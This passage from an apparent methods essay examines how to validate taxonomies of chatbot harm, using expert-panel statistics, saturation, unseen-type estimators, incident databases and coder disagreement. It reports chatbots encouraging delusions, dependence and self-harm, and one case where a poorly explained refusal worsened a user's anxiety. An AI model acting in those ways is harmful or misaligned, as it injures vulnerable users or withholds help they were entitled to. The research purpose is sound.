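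The oldest statistic in common use comes from Charles Lawshe, an industrial psychologist who in 1975 wanted a way to defend employment tests in the face of new civil rights law. Experts rate each item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who chose "essential". It is 1 if they all did, 0 if half did and −1 if nobody did. If eight out of ten experts call emotional reliance an essential category, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.60.

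Whether 0.60 is high enough depends on whose table the researchers use. Lawshe published a table of minimum values, calculated by a colleague, Lowell Schipper, to exclude results that could easily arise by chance. Neither man left a record of the method. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) gives lower values, based on an attempt to reconstruct the method. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) identifies two errors in that reconstruction. Wilson and colleagues left out a standard correction for approximating whole numbers of experts with a smooth curve. They also misread the output of a spreadsheet function, so their exact calculation required one expert too few.

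| Table | Minimum for ten experts, one-tailed 5% test | Does 0.60 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawshe (1975) | 0.62 | No |
| Wilson and colleagues | 0.52 | Yes |
| Ayre and Scally | 0.80 | No |

Ayre and Scally are right, as a hand calculation shows. If ten experts each decided by tossing a coin, eight or more would choose "essential" in 56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 5.5% of the time, which is just above the 5% limit. Nine or more would do so 1.1% of the time, so a category needs nine votes. Lawshe's original figure also requires nine, because ten experts can't produce a ratio between 0.60 and 0.80.

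Passing the test is evidence only that more than half of such experts would call the category essential. With seven experts, a single dissenter is enough to reject a category, but with 40 experts, a category passes even if 14 think it inessential. The test also compares the votes with coin tosses, which is debatable because the experts have three options. If they picked among the three at random, eight or more out of ten would choose "essential" only 0.3% of the time, so emotional reliance would pass easily.

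Ten experts are also too few for a precise estimate. If they are a random sample of a larger group and eight of them call the category essential, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group that would do so is 44% to 97%.

### Indices for a category and for a whole taxonomy

Nursing researchers more often use the content validity index. Experts rate each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant), and the item-level index is the share who answer 3 or 4. By convention, an item needs about 0.78 with six to ten experts, and unanimous approval with five or fewer.

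A formula with the same form as kappa corrects the index for chance. If A out of N experts call a category relevant, and P is the probability that exactly A would do so by tossing coins, the corrected index is (A/N − P) / (1 − P). When eight out of ten experts call a category relevant, P is 45/1,024, or 0.044, and the corrected index is (0.80 − 0.044) / (1 − 0.044) = 0.79. Researchers usually call anything above 0.74 excellent and 0.60 to 0.74 good.

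This correction is weakest in very small panels, where it matters most. If every expert approves a category, the corrected index is 1.00 regardless of panel size, even though three experts deciding by coin toss would all approve it one time in eight.

The scale-level index summarises a whole instrument. Suppose ten experts rate an invented taxonomy with five categories.

| Category | Experts answering 3 or 4 | Item-level index | Corrected for chance |
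|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delusional belief | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional reliance | 8 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Nightly use | 7 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Averaging the item-level indices gives a scale-level index of 0.90, which just meets the usual cut-off. Taking the share of items that every expert approved gives 0.60, well short of the usual cut-off of 0.80 for that method. *The content validity index* (2006), a critique of how nurse researchers report these figures, found that both methods were in use and that it was not always clear which one a study had used.

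Averaging also hides that "nightly use" fails on its own. As with the pooled kappa in the last section, the remedy is to publish a figure for every category. Terwee and colleagues grade the quality of a validation study by its lowest rating on any standard rather than by an average, reasoning that good features can't compensate for bad ones. That would be a sensible rule for a taxonomy whose makers intend to publish a separate count for each category.

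A category that gets eight votes out of ten fails by Lawshe's ratio but rates as excellent by the corrected index, partly because the index accepts a rating of "quite relevant" where the ratio requires "essential". A claim that experts validated a taxonomy means little unless it comes with the question they answered, the number who answered it and the results for each category.

### Interviewing the coders

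Cognitive interviews test comprehensibility. In health research, an interviewer asks patients what each question in a questionnaire means to them and how they reached their answer. The COSMIN standards call for recording and transcribing these interviews, and some panelists wanted recordings to capture facial expressions and puzzlement. A study that tests comprehensibility only with a survey is rated "doubtful".

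Interviewers can use the same technique with coders, giving them a codebook entry and a conversation and asking them to think aloud while choosing a label. For example, Moore and colleagues' code for suicidal thoughts requires a user to express them explicitly. Two coders might both decide that the code doesn't apply to a user who says that a suicidal character in a novel is "partly me". One explains that "explicitly" means using a word such as "suicide" or "die". The other thinks any first-person statement of wanting to die is explicit, but believes this user may only share the character's loneliness. Their labels match, so they count as agreement when kappa is calculated. But the coders would probably disagree about a user who writes "I don't plan to be around next year", and the interviewer can learn that they read the code differently before that happens.

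Moore and colleagues partly checked this by comparing their own labels with the model's over three rounds, but the comparison could not have exposed a misreading they shared with the model.

### Who is an expert on chatbot harm?

For questionnaires, Terwee and colleagues regard patients as the primary experts. For this reason, the Delphi study's steering committee changed its term for clinicians and researchers from "experts" to "professionals". Wallach and colleagues similarly call members of the groups that an AI system might demean "experiential experts". They imagine such a person pointing out that a list of demeaning phrases omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

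Clinicians can judge whether a definition of delusions or suicidal intent matches the recognised symptom. Moore and colleagues had a psychiatrist on their team to guide them. But clinicians may have seen few patients whose problems involved a chatbot, and emotional reliance on software has no long clinical history. Policy staff at chatbot companies know what ordinary traffic contains and which distinctions reviewers can make quickly, but their employers have an interest in how large the published numbers are. People whom a chatbot has harmed know things that neither other group can observe, such as what they stopped doing because of it, though each knows mainly their own case.

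It seems best to consult different people on different questions. Those who were harmed are the best source of candidate categories, and should have a say in whether a definition fits their experience. Clinicians should judge any category that borrows a clinical term. Policy staff and coders can say whether a definition is usable. Health researchers already combine such groups. For example, *Content validity of mobility measures in arthrogryposis multiplex congenita*, a study of a rare joint condition, drew on both clinicians and people with lived experience.

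### Twenty-one psychological impacts

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) started its taxonomy from a survey of 283 US adults who had experienced mental health problems and said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Participants described what they had been doing, what the chatbot did and how it affected them. After exclusions, this produced 290 scenarios.

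Two of the researchers read about a quarter of the responses and drew up initial categories. Four researchers then refined these, merging some and splitting others, and collected examples to test the boundaries between categories. The whole team settled by consensus on a final version with 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 negative psychological impacts and 15 kinds of user context. The impacts include over-reliance, emotional attachment, social withdrawal, reinforcement of false beliefs, existential crisis and loss of agency.

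Chandra and colleagues next held three one-hour online workshops, partly to validate the taxonomy and check that it was complete. The seven participants came from an advisory board on technology and mental health. Chandra and colleagues call them experts because they had lived with mental health problems and represented communities of people who had. They did not take part as clinicians. The first session was about understanding the risks, the second about choosing the most important, and the third about designing solutions. The researchers met weekly to look for refinements suggested by the first two sessions.

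This is good evidence that the categories come from real experience. One participant who had asked a chatbot about reducing anxiety said that a poorly explained refusal made the anxiety worse, and a committee working from published papers might never have listed a refusal to help as a cause of harm. The evidence for relevance is weaker. Chandra and colleagues report no content validity ratio or index in the paper's main text, so readers can't tell which of the 21 impacts the seven participants thought central and which they merely accepted. Even if the group had spent the first two workshops entirely on checking the 55 categories, it would have had about two minutes for each.

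Formal ratings might have changed the list. One of the 21 impacts is erosion of trust in AI, illustrated by a participant who concluded that "advice from AI agents should not be trusted" after a chatbot suggested calling the police on the participant's mother. Many experts would consider that a healthy conclusion. "Regret over technology use" is similarly doubtful as a harm. Including these impacts would raise the count of harms, and some of the increase would come from people learning to be careful.

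The survey's recruitment also limited the harms it could find. Participants had to know that a chatbot had affected them badly, which excluded anyone who still believes what a chatbot told them about a secret mission, even though the list includes reinforcement of false beliefs. Moore and colleagues partly avoided this problem by accepting chat logs from relatives as well as users. The survey sample was also young and almost entirely English-speaking, and 70% of the scenarios involved ChatGPT.

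Chandra and colleagues separate behaviours from impacts, which is useful for anyone building a flagger. They combined survey responses into short stories. In two of these, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion to someone who is upset. John, who is restless but coping, loses some trust in the chatbot. The chatbot tells Leah, who is struggling with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she suffers physical harm. A flagger that detects harmful suggestions would treat the two conversations alike, so its category may represent the chatbot's behaviour very well but represent either harm poorly.

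### Does agreement among experts show relevance?

Every panel method assumes that if experts agree a category is relevant, it probably is. Svihla and Gallup tested part of this assumption while developing a survey of "framing agency", meaning students' power to decide how to define a design problem. Six professors rated 52 genuine questions mixed with 17 decoys on other subjects, such as motivation. Svihla and Gallup suspected that experts would be reluctant to reject questions from their own fields.

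On the four-point scale, the decoy questions averaged 2.1 from experts in the decoy's subject and 2.6 from the other raters. The gap was widest for decoys about self-regulated learning, which scored 1.8 from raters who had published on the subject and 3.2 from those who had not. Non-specialists would have kept most of these questions. With six raters this is only suggestive, but it is worrying for harm taxonomies. A panel of policy staff may approve a badly conceived category of delusion because it sounds related, where a psychiatrist would see that it describes something else.

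Experts in the right field could be misled too. Both groups gave decoys about identity and interest an average rating of 2.6, and two specialists wanted to keep them all because interest affects how engaged students are. That suggests interest is connected with the concept, but not that it is part of it. Svihla and Gallup recommend a second scale on which experts can mark an item as related, or even predictive, but not relevant. Experts could then mark "nightly use" as a possible sign of emotional reliance without classifying it as a form of reliance.

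A more basic objection is that experts may agree because they share a blind spot. Ten clinicians with similar training might all reject a harm that none of them was taught to recognise. Ten employees of one company might all approve the company's definition, giving it a perfect content validity ratio. The ratio is the same whether experts agree because of what they know or because they share a background.

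Choosing panel members from different backgrounds makes them less likely to all miss the same problem. Reporting each group's ratings separately shows disagreements that a combined index would hide, such as when clinicians approve a category that people who were harmed reject. Decoy categories such as "nightly use" help identify panels that approve everything. Even with these measures, a panel can approve a category unanimously and still be wrong, so a poor rating is more informative than a good one. If knowledgeable people can't agree that a category belongs to a harm, nobody should present a count of that category as a count of the harm.

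Another objection is that experts find it much easier to judge a category's name than to judge what coders or a flagger will do with it. Wallach and colleagues observe that getting experts' advice on a concept is especially hard once the debate turns to instruments, because few people outside machine learning can engage with instruments. An expert who sees the heading "suicide risk" will call it essential. Only someone who also sees the rule under that heading and the conversations it flags will discover that most of those conversations come from novelists, nurses and worried friends.

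Researchers could address this by having the panel read a sample of labelled and unlabelled conversations for each category, including borderline ones, and judge whether each is an instance of the harm. The experts will not always agree, as OpenAI found when its clinicians judged chatbot replies, but their disagreements will at least be about the material that goes into the count. The main drawback is the labour, since ten experts reading 20 conversations for each of Moore and colleagues' 28 codes would make 5,600 judgments, many of them about distressing material. Researchers could start with the categories whose counts they intend to publish.

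## Whether any harm is missing: exhaustiveness

A flagger can only count harms that have a category, so the third premise in the argument from flags to harm is that the taxonomy covers every harm in scope.

Adding a category called "other" makes any taxonomy formally exhaustive, because every case then fits somewhere. A taxonomy with only "self-harm" and "other" is as exhaustive in this sense as one with hundreds of categories. Substantive exhaustiveness is harder, because it requires an informative category for every important harm. If a chatbot convinces a user that they have overturned modern physics and a coder labels the conversation "other", the total will be right, but nobody reading it will learn that chatbots encourage delusions. A category as broad as "psychological harm" would hide this almost as well.

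Nobody can prove that a taxonomy is substantively exhaustive. A proof would need a complete list of harms to compare it with, and anyone who had that list would use it as the taxonomy. A new model or a new way of using chatbots could also produce a harm that did not exist when the list was written. Researchers can only look for missing harms. A search that finds none is good evidence that the taxonomy is exhaustive only if the search would probably have found a missing harm had there been one.

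### Reading until nothing new appears

Qualitative researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing. Many simply declare that they have reached it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a way to calculate it. Researchers count the themes in the first few interviews, usually four to six, then count the new themes in the next two or three. If six interviews produce 20 themes and the next three add one more, the new information is 1/20, or 5%, which meets the looser of the paper's two suggested thresholds. The stricter threshold is zero. Meeting either one does not guarantee that saturation has occurred.

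Interviews can saturate quickly. Guest and colleagues cite a study of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, in which 92% of the 114 themes appeared in the first 12 interviews. The other 48 added about nine more. But interviewers ask everyone about the same subject, whereas people talk to chatbots about all kinds of subjects, and most harms are rare. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* points out that small samples find only the most common themes. In the simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017), the sample size needed to find every code depended more on how likely each code was to turn up than on the number of codes.

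Suppose a harm occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, a higher rate than Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential for reality distortion. A random sample of 400 conversations would have a 67% chance of containing no cases. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require about 3,000 conversations. A researcher who stops after three conversations with no new themes has therefore learned almost nothing about harms this rare.

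Researchers can find new harms more efficiently by looking where they are likely to be, such as in complaints or the logs of very heavy users. In Van Rijnsoever's simulations, choosing each source because it would add something new required far fewer sources than choosing at random. But researchers can only choose well if they have some idea of where to look.

*Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four meanings of "saturation", two of which are easy to confuse here. Researchers may mean that new data produced no new codes, or that they had found enough examples of codes they chose in advance. Finding plenty of examples for every category in a taxonomy is not evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

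Using a language model as the coder creates the opposite problem. According to *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (2024), the model's chance of producing a new code never falls to zero, possibly because it analyses each interview independently. Someone then has to decide which new codes are new ideas and which are new names for old ones.

### What coders put under "other"

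An "other" category is more useful if coders have to explain why they chose it. Coders for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, could choose "Other" when no existing category applied, but then had to pick from a list of hazards not yet in the taxonomy or describe the hazard in their own words. The researchers later turned these answers into finer categories, and the published taxonomy has 12 core categories and 9 fine-grained ones.

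The contents of "other" matter more than its size. Suppose two taxonomies each leave 2% of harmful conversations there. In the first, those conversations have nothing in common. In the second, nearly all of them involve chatbots discouraging users from seeing their families, so only the second taxonomy clearly needs another category.

Some taxonomies use a single category for both "other" and "uncertain". *Opir* (2026), which trains safety classifiers on a taxonomy with 996 labels, still has a top-level category called "other or uncertain". Many cases in such a category could mean that the taxonomy is missing harms, or that coders couldn't choose between the existing categories. It would be better to record the two kinds of cases separately.

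A nearly empty "other" category can be misleading too. Coders in a hurry may choose the nearest category even if it fits badly. They may also miss a harm they have no name for and mark the conversation harmless. In Moore and colleagues' procedure, a harmful message that matched none of the codes went unlabelled. One remedy is to ask coders, before they see any categories, whether anything in a conversation seems harmful. The conversations they call harmful but later can't classify are the most likely to reveal a missing category.

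### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists estimate how many species they failed to catch, and the same estimators can be applied to harms. In an invented example, researchers collect 400 harmful conversations at random. Coders assign each conversation to one type of harm and find 28 types, six of which appear only once and three only twice.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next harmful conversation will show a new type by dividing the number of types seen only once by the number of conversations, which gives 6/400, or 1.5%. Each of the six conversations with those types would have shown a new type if it had come last, and the other 394 would not, so the chance for the next conversation should be about the same. With so few types seen once, the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 3.2%.

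The Chao1 estimator addresses how many types exist. It adds to the number of types observed the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

28 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 34

At least six types are therefore probably missing. This is a lower bound because any number of types could be too rare to appear in 400 conversations. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species, uses a related estimator, Chao2, that allows an item to belong to several types. Another estimator, Good–Toulmin, forecasts how many new types a further sample would reveal. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it works well if the new sample is no larger than the original but can become unstable if it is larger.

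These estimates depend on how coders count types. Suppose two of the six types seen once are "encourages fasting" and "praises extreme weight loss". One coder could reasonably merge them, while another could reasonably split a type seen twice into two types seen once.

| Decision | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Good–Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original types | 28 | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 34 |
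| Merge two types seen once | 27 | 4 | 4 | 1.0% | 29 |
| Split one type seen twice | 29 | 8 | 2 | 2.0% | 45 |

The estimated number of missing types can change from six to two or sixteen, depending on a decision about two conversations. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in wearable sensor data. When they divided 14 physical activities into 78 finer states, a larger share of cases fell into states with too few examples.

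The estimators also assume that the sample is random and the population stable, and chatbot data usually violate both assumptions. If a flagger picked the 400 harmful conversations, they will mostly show harms that the flagger already had categories for, so the estimate will be low even if many harms are missing. Conversations from the same user also often resemble each other. A delusion that affects one person may appear in 40 of that person's conversations, so it looks common and adds nothing to the number of types seen once. Counting each type once per user would help, but Moore and colleagues' data would then be a sample of only 19. The population also changes because companies replace their models every few months, so an estimate from last year's conversations does not cover harms that a new model introduces.

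*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that write software, though not to chatbot harms. The researchers drew sessions at random from a set of 4,961. A language model described the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 types, or 451 with a different grouping method. At first, the chance that the next session would show a new type of failure was about 15%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that this chance had fallen below 10%.

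Their method addresses a problem that also affects saturation. People tend to check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, so a chance run with nothing new is likely to end the search. An ordinary Good–Turing confidence bound is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, but theirs is valid whenever the researcher stops. It can also correct for a sample that over-represents some kinds of task if the researcher knows by how much, which would be hard to establish for volunteers' chat logs.

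No estimator of this kind accounts for severity, a limitation that Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge. The taxonomy is good enough if the missing 1.5% consists of odd but trivial complaints, but not if it includes a chatbot helping a user plan a suicide.

### Testing a taxonomy on outside incidents

Researchers can also take incidents that others collected and check whether each one fits an informative category. One source is the AI Incident Database, which held more than 750 incidents in 2024. Another is *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed more than 700 incidents from that database and elsewhere and kept 68 harmful conversations with enough of the text on public record.

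If coders could place all 68 incidents in a taxonomy's categories, up to about 4% of such incidents might still have no category, at the 95% confidence level. The result would also apply only to incidents like these. The collection includes only conversations that could harm the company that deployed the chatbot, for example by damaging its reputation, and that someone published in full or in significant part. A screenshot can capture a chatbot insulting a customer much more easily than an attachment that grew over six months. This may be why none of the ten categories that Le Jeune and colleagues derived is specifically about delusion or dependence. The nearest is "vulnerable individual misguidance", which includes encouraging self-harm and failing to direct users to professional help.

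The collection exposes gaps in content-policy taxonomies. OpenAI's moderation system flagged only 8 of the 68 conversations. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which ordinary content filters are not built to detect, so many of the misses are weak evidence of how well the filter applies its own categories. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged 61 when the researchers gave it their ten categories. Some of that improvement must come from using a more capable model. The researchers had also derived the categories from these same incidents, so the result can't show that the categories are exhaustive.

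### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly risked doing so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involve robotaxis and recommendation algorithms as well as chatbots.

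Jiao and colleagues started with categories from earlier taxonomies and revised them after coding a pilot set. Two coders then independently gave each incident one code for harm to an individual, one for harm to society and one for the main failure behind it. On a random sample of 150 incidents, before the coders discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for the "worst-case" flag, which marked incidents where reports could not confirm that harm had fully occurred. The researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

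Despite their paper's title, Jiao and colleagues did not run any benchmarks, so their study can't show which harms a particular benchmark would miss. They argue that benchmarks test a model's outputs, while most of the incidents they studied had other main causes. They attributed 196 to the model's behaviour and 779 to how people and organisations deployed and used AI. In one case, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates who had never used it. In another, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot, and Jiao and colleagues observe that this could have happened without any single message breaking a safety rule.

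The study's pilot coding offers more direct evidence about missing categories. The researchers found cases that the types in general-purpose taxonomies couldn't describe without losing something important, so they added several types, mainly sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. The first three account for 526 incidents (316, 131 and 79), or 40% of the total. The broad categories inherited from earlier taxonomies, such as "psychological" harm, could hold such cases, so a formal check for exhaustiveness would have found no gap, even though the most common type of harm to children had no suitable name.

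The coders assigned no category of individual harm to 112 incidents (8%) because the reports had too little detail, so this figure doesn't measure missing categories. Fourteen types of individual harm had no incidents. One of them, "anxiety / distress", is probably a duplicate, because the coders labeled 36 incidents "emotional distress", which the researchers describe as covering anxiety.

Coders could record only one harm per incident, so they left out some harms that did have a category. They recorded the 14-year-old's case as loss of life, and only the failure code reflects his attachment to the chatbot. Over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design was the main failure in 146 incidents, but only 49 of those have a psychological harm code. Searching only the harm codes for dependence would therefore miss much of the evidence.

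The biggest weakness of all such collections is that they rely on journalists, courts and regulators, who notice sudden, shocking events more readily than gradual harm. Jiao and colleagues warn that their data probably under-count dependence and subtle persuasion, and the data include no children's accounts in their own words. Using several incident databases helps less than it seems to, because they all rely mainly on the same kinds of public reports.

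### Two lists and one blind spot

When two teams build taxonomies separately, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many types of harm both missed. Suppose one team lists 28 types and another lists 20, of which 16 appear on both lists. The first team found 16 of the second team's 20 types, or 80%. If it found 80% of all types, there are 28/0.8 = 35 types in total. The two lists contain 32 types between them, so about three are missing from both. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

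The calculation assumes that a harm found by one team was no more likely than any other harm to be found by the second team. Real taxonomies rarely meet this condition. Jiao and colleagues started from earlier taxonomies, as did MLCommons, an industry consortium that also interviewed experts for its safety benchmark. Teams that read the same papers will produce similar lists, so the estimate of how many harms both missed will be too low.

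Comparing taxonomies can miss a harm that all of them omit, such as delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over a long conversation. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) includes a table that compares the benchmark's categories with those of other taxonomies and lists the categories that the benchmark lacks. For the safety filters of Google, OpenAI and the moderation company Hive, these include profanity, politics, harassment and spam-like promotion. None of the three has a category for delusion, and neither does the benchmark, so someone who compared the four lists in 2024 would have found many differences but not this gap. By October 2025, OpenAI was estimating how many of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

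A different kind of source could have revealed the gap earlier. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues had already derived a category for reinforcement of false beliefs from their survey. The survey's omissions differed from those of a list of prohibited content, so comparing a company's taxonomy with one built from users' reports is a much better test of exhaustiveness than comparing it with another company's.

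### Harms that a transcript cannot show

Saturation, "other" categories and species estimators can only find harms that coders can see in transcripts, and some harms happen after the conversation ends. A user might follow a chatbot's advice to leave a partner, feel grateful for a year and then regret it. A few users in Sharma and colleagues' study returned to the chatbot and expressed regret, but most people have no reason to, so reading more transcripts would not reveal their regret.

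Dependence may be visible only across many conversations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot every evening what to cook, what to wear and how to reply to a friend. Each conversation is harmless, but after 300 of them the user may be unable to make small decisions alone. A coder who reads one conversation at a time will still correctly label all 300 as harmless. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues that harm from companion chatbots develops through repeated exchanges, and that earlier taxonomies miss this because they code the chatbot's behaviour in isolation. Its taxonomy pairs what a vulnerable user discloses with how the chatbot responds, and follows these pairs over time. A category for dependence has to be applied to users rather than to single conversations, which requires linking each person's conversations and reduces their privacy.

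Other harms are too diffuse to find in any one person's records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes reports that YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the election. The editors saw a danger to society, but it was unclear whether any individual viewer had been harmed. They also found it inherently difficult to know whether an intangible harm had occurred or merely could have.

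Researchers can look for some of these harms outside transcripts. *Frictionless Love* (2026) extracted 10,852 sentences describing negative consequences in posts by users of AI companions. In such posts, users can mention lost sleep or a neglected marriage that they never discussed with the chatbot. The posts come only from people who noticed a problem and chose to write about it, so they are better for finding candidate categories than for estimating how common each harm is.

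Some of those candidates will be impossible to apply to a transcript. A category called "later regret", for example, would only lead a flagger to guess. It is more honest to describe the taxonomy as covering harms visible in a single conversation, and to list the known harms it leaves out. A company that did this could still report zero cases of dependence, but only if it had looked at users rather than conversations.

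## Disputes over where one category ends and another begins

The fourth premise in the argument from flags to harm is that the boundaries between categories are settled. Even a taxonomy with a category for every harm can leave coders unsure which one a conversation belongs in. Careless coding can look like a boundary dispute, but more training won't resolve a real one, because coders who know the codebook well still find either no answer in it or two conflicting answers.

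Coders could disagree about the hard conversation for at least five reasons. In that conversation, a novelist asks a chatbot about an overdose and later says that the character is partly themselves. The chatbot then tells the novelist that it alone understands them.

### Five disputes about one conversation

Some categories overlap. For example, hate speech and harassment both include threats against a person. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how four coders labelled a request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Two did not call it harassment, probably because they had already classed it as hate speech. A coder who has labelled the hard conversation self-harm may make the same mistake and not consider whether the chatbot's last reply also encourages emotional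 reliance.

Coders can also agree on a definition but apply it to different amounts of text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes sexual role-play on the gaming platform that escalates gradually and relies on implicit context. A coder reading one message at a time could easily miss it, and could just as easily misread the remark about the character in the hard conversation. Labelling whole conversations helps, but it can overcount harmful conversations. Suppose a conversation counts as harmful whenever one of its messages does, and coders wrongly flag one harmless message in 1,000. A harmless conversation of 200 messages then has an 18% chance of counting as harmful.

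Berlin and Swanda give each category an intent label, for attempts to cause or obtain harm, and a content label, for harmful material that appears in the conversation. Either can apply without the other. A harmful request that the chatbot refuses gets only the intent label. In the hard conversation, the chatbot's claim that it alone understands the user is content that the user never requested. If the chatbot also explained how to overdose, that would be content too, but the intent label would depend on why the user asked. With only one label per category, a count would combine cases where the user is in danger with cases where the chatbot behaves badly.

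Intent remains hard to judge even when it is separated from content. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), coders read single prompts that an automated classifier had found borderline and inferred what the users wanted. Their kappa for whether a prompt was safe or harmful was 0.55, and their labels contradicted the prompts' original labels 28% of the time.

Fiction is one reason intent is hard to judge, and codebooks treat it differently. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance games, counts insults to fictional characters as toxic because they affect the community, even though nobody can harm a character. Berlin and Swanda exclude hostility towards fictional characters but tell coders to disregard the fictional framing when role-play targets a real person. Flaggers can also mistake games for threats. *Clio* (2024), which describes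 a tool for finding patterns in Claude conversations, reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A conversation that starts as fiction and becomes partly true is hard to label, because a rule that excludes fiction would fit only its first half. A self-harm codebook could instead tell coders to disregard the fictional framing once a user identifies with the character.

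Coders who agree on all of this may still disagree about severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) rates chatbot responses about invading someone's privacy from level 1 (discussion) to level 4 (instructions a user could act on). On a similar scale for self-harm, telling the novelist how the other characters might react to an overdose would score low, and naming a drug and a dose would score high. Whether the conversation counts depends on the cut-off. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses five severity tiers and tests moderation at three levels of strictness, because different services need different cut-offs.

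People often agree on which harms are worse but not on how severe each one is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models harm disabled people, four coders ranked categories of harm in almost the same order (correlation 0.99). But their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so applying one cut-off to each coder's ratings could produce very different counts.

Researchers often settle severity disputes with a default, which also affects how many items fall in each category. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) used "medium" when one coder saw a parody and another saw serious hate speech. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the two coders labelled ambiguous cases non-harmful.

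### One label or several

Mutually exclusive categories are useful when someone needs to add up the counts, because each case is then counted only once, or when each case has to go to a single team of reviewers. Severity levels must be mutually exclusive because a conversation can't be both mild and severe.

If each conversation can be assigned only one kind of harm, the categories usually need an order of priority. If self-harm ranks above emotional reliance, a conversation involving both counts only as self-harm. The figure for emotional reliance then excludes conversations that also involve a more urgent harm, which few readers would guess from the category's name. Jiao and colleagues lost information in this way by allowing only one harm code per incident.

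Multi-label coding avoids this problem but takes much more work, since with 15 categories each item needs 15 decisions. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three datasets in which the researchers paid for full labels on 10,000 validation and test items but gave the 88,762 training items one label each. Fully labelling the training items would have taken about 1.3 million decisions. Coders given long lists of categories also take shortcuts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, workers often marked every category true or every category false until the researchers set quality criteria.

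Checking multi-label coding is hard too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a language model labeled 60 Reddit posts about AI harms, assigning 129 labels in total from a set of 59. Two researchers judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct, and agreed on 71.7% of the posts. They judged only the labels the model had assigned, so they could not find any it had missed.

Multi-label counts, like OpenAI's weekly figures, can't be added up because one conversation may be counted under several labels. Publishing the number of conversations with at least one label is an easy solution.

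### Three hundred lines on harassment

Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, argue that many boundary disputes arise because definitions are too short. Most taxonomies in use define each category in a sentence or two. Berlin and Swanda instead write a long document for each category, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign. It also includes a flowchart for checking these requirements in order, rulings on neighbouring categories, worked examples, and a policy on how readily to flag a doubtful case.

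A language model writes most of the draft under a person's direction. Models from different companies then use the draft to label the same conversations. When they disagree, a model traces the disagreement to a section and proposes a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

Berlin and Swanda tested constitutions for hate speech, harassment and non-violent crime, first on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. GPT-5.4 labelled the conversations six times, once with each of four published taxonomies, Cisco's own one-paragraph definition and the constitution. Four human coders also labelled them using the constitution. For hate speech, any two of these sources disagreed on 3 to 20 items per 1,000. For non-violent crime, the range was 209 to 587 per 1,000, because a paragraph leaves unclear whether the category includes everything from copyright infringement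 to drug manufacture. Two taxonomies could therefore use the same category name but result in different labels for more than half of a test set.

Berlin and Swanda next compared three of the human coders with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), all using the constitution. They counted how often each trio was not unanimous about intent.

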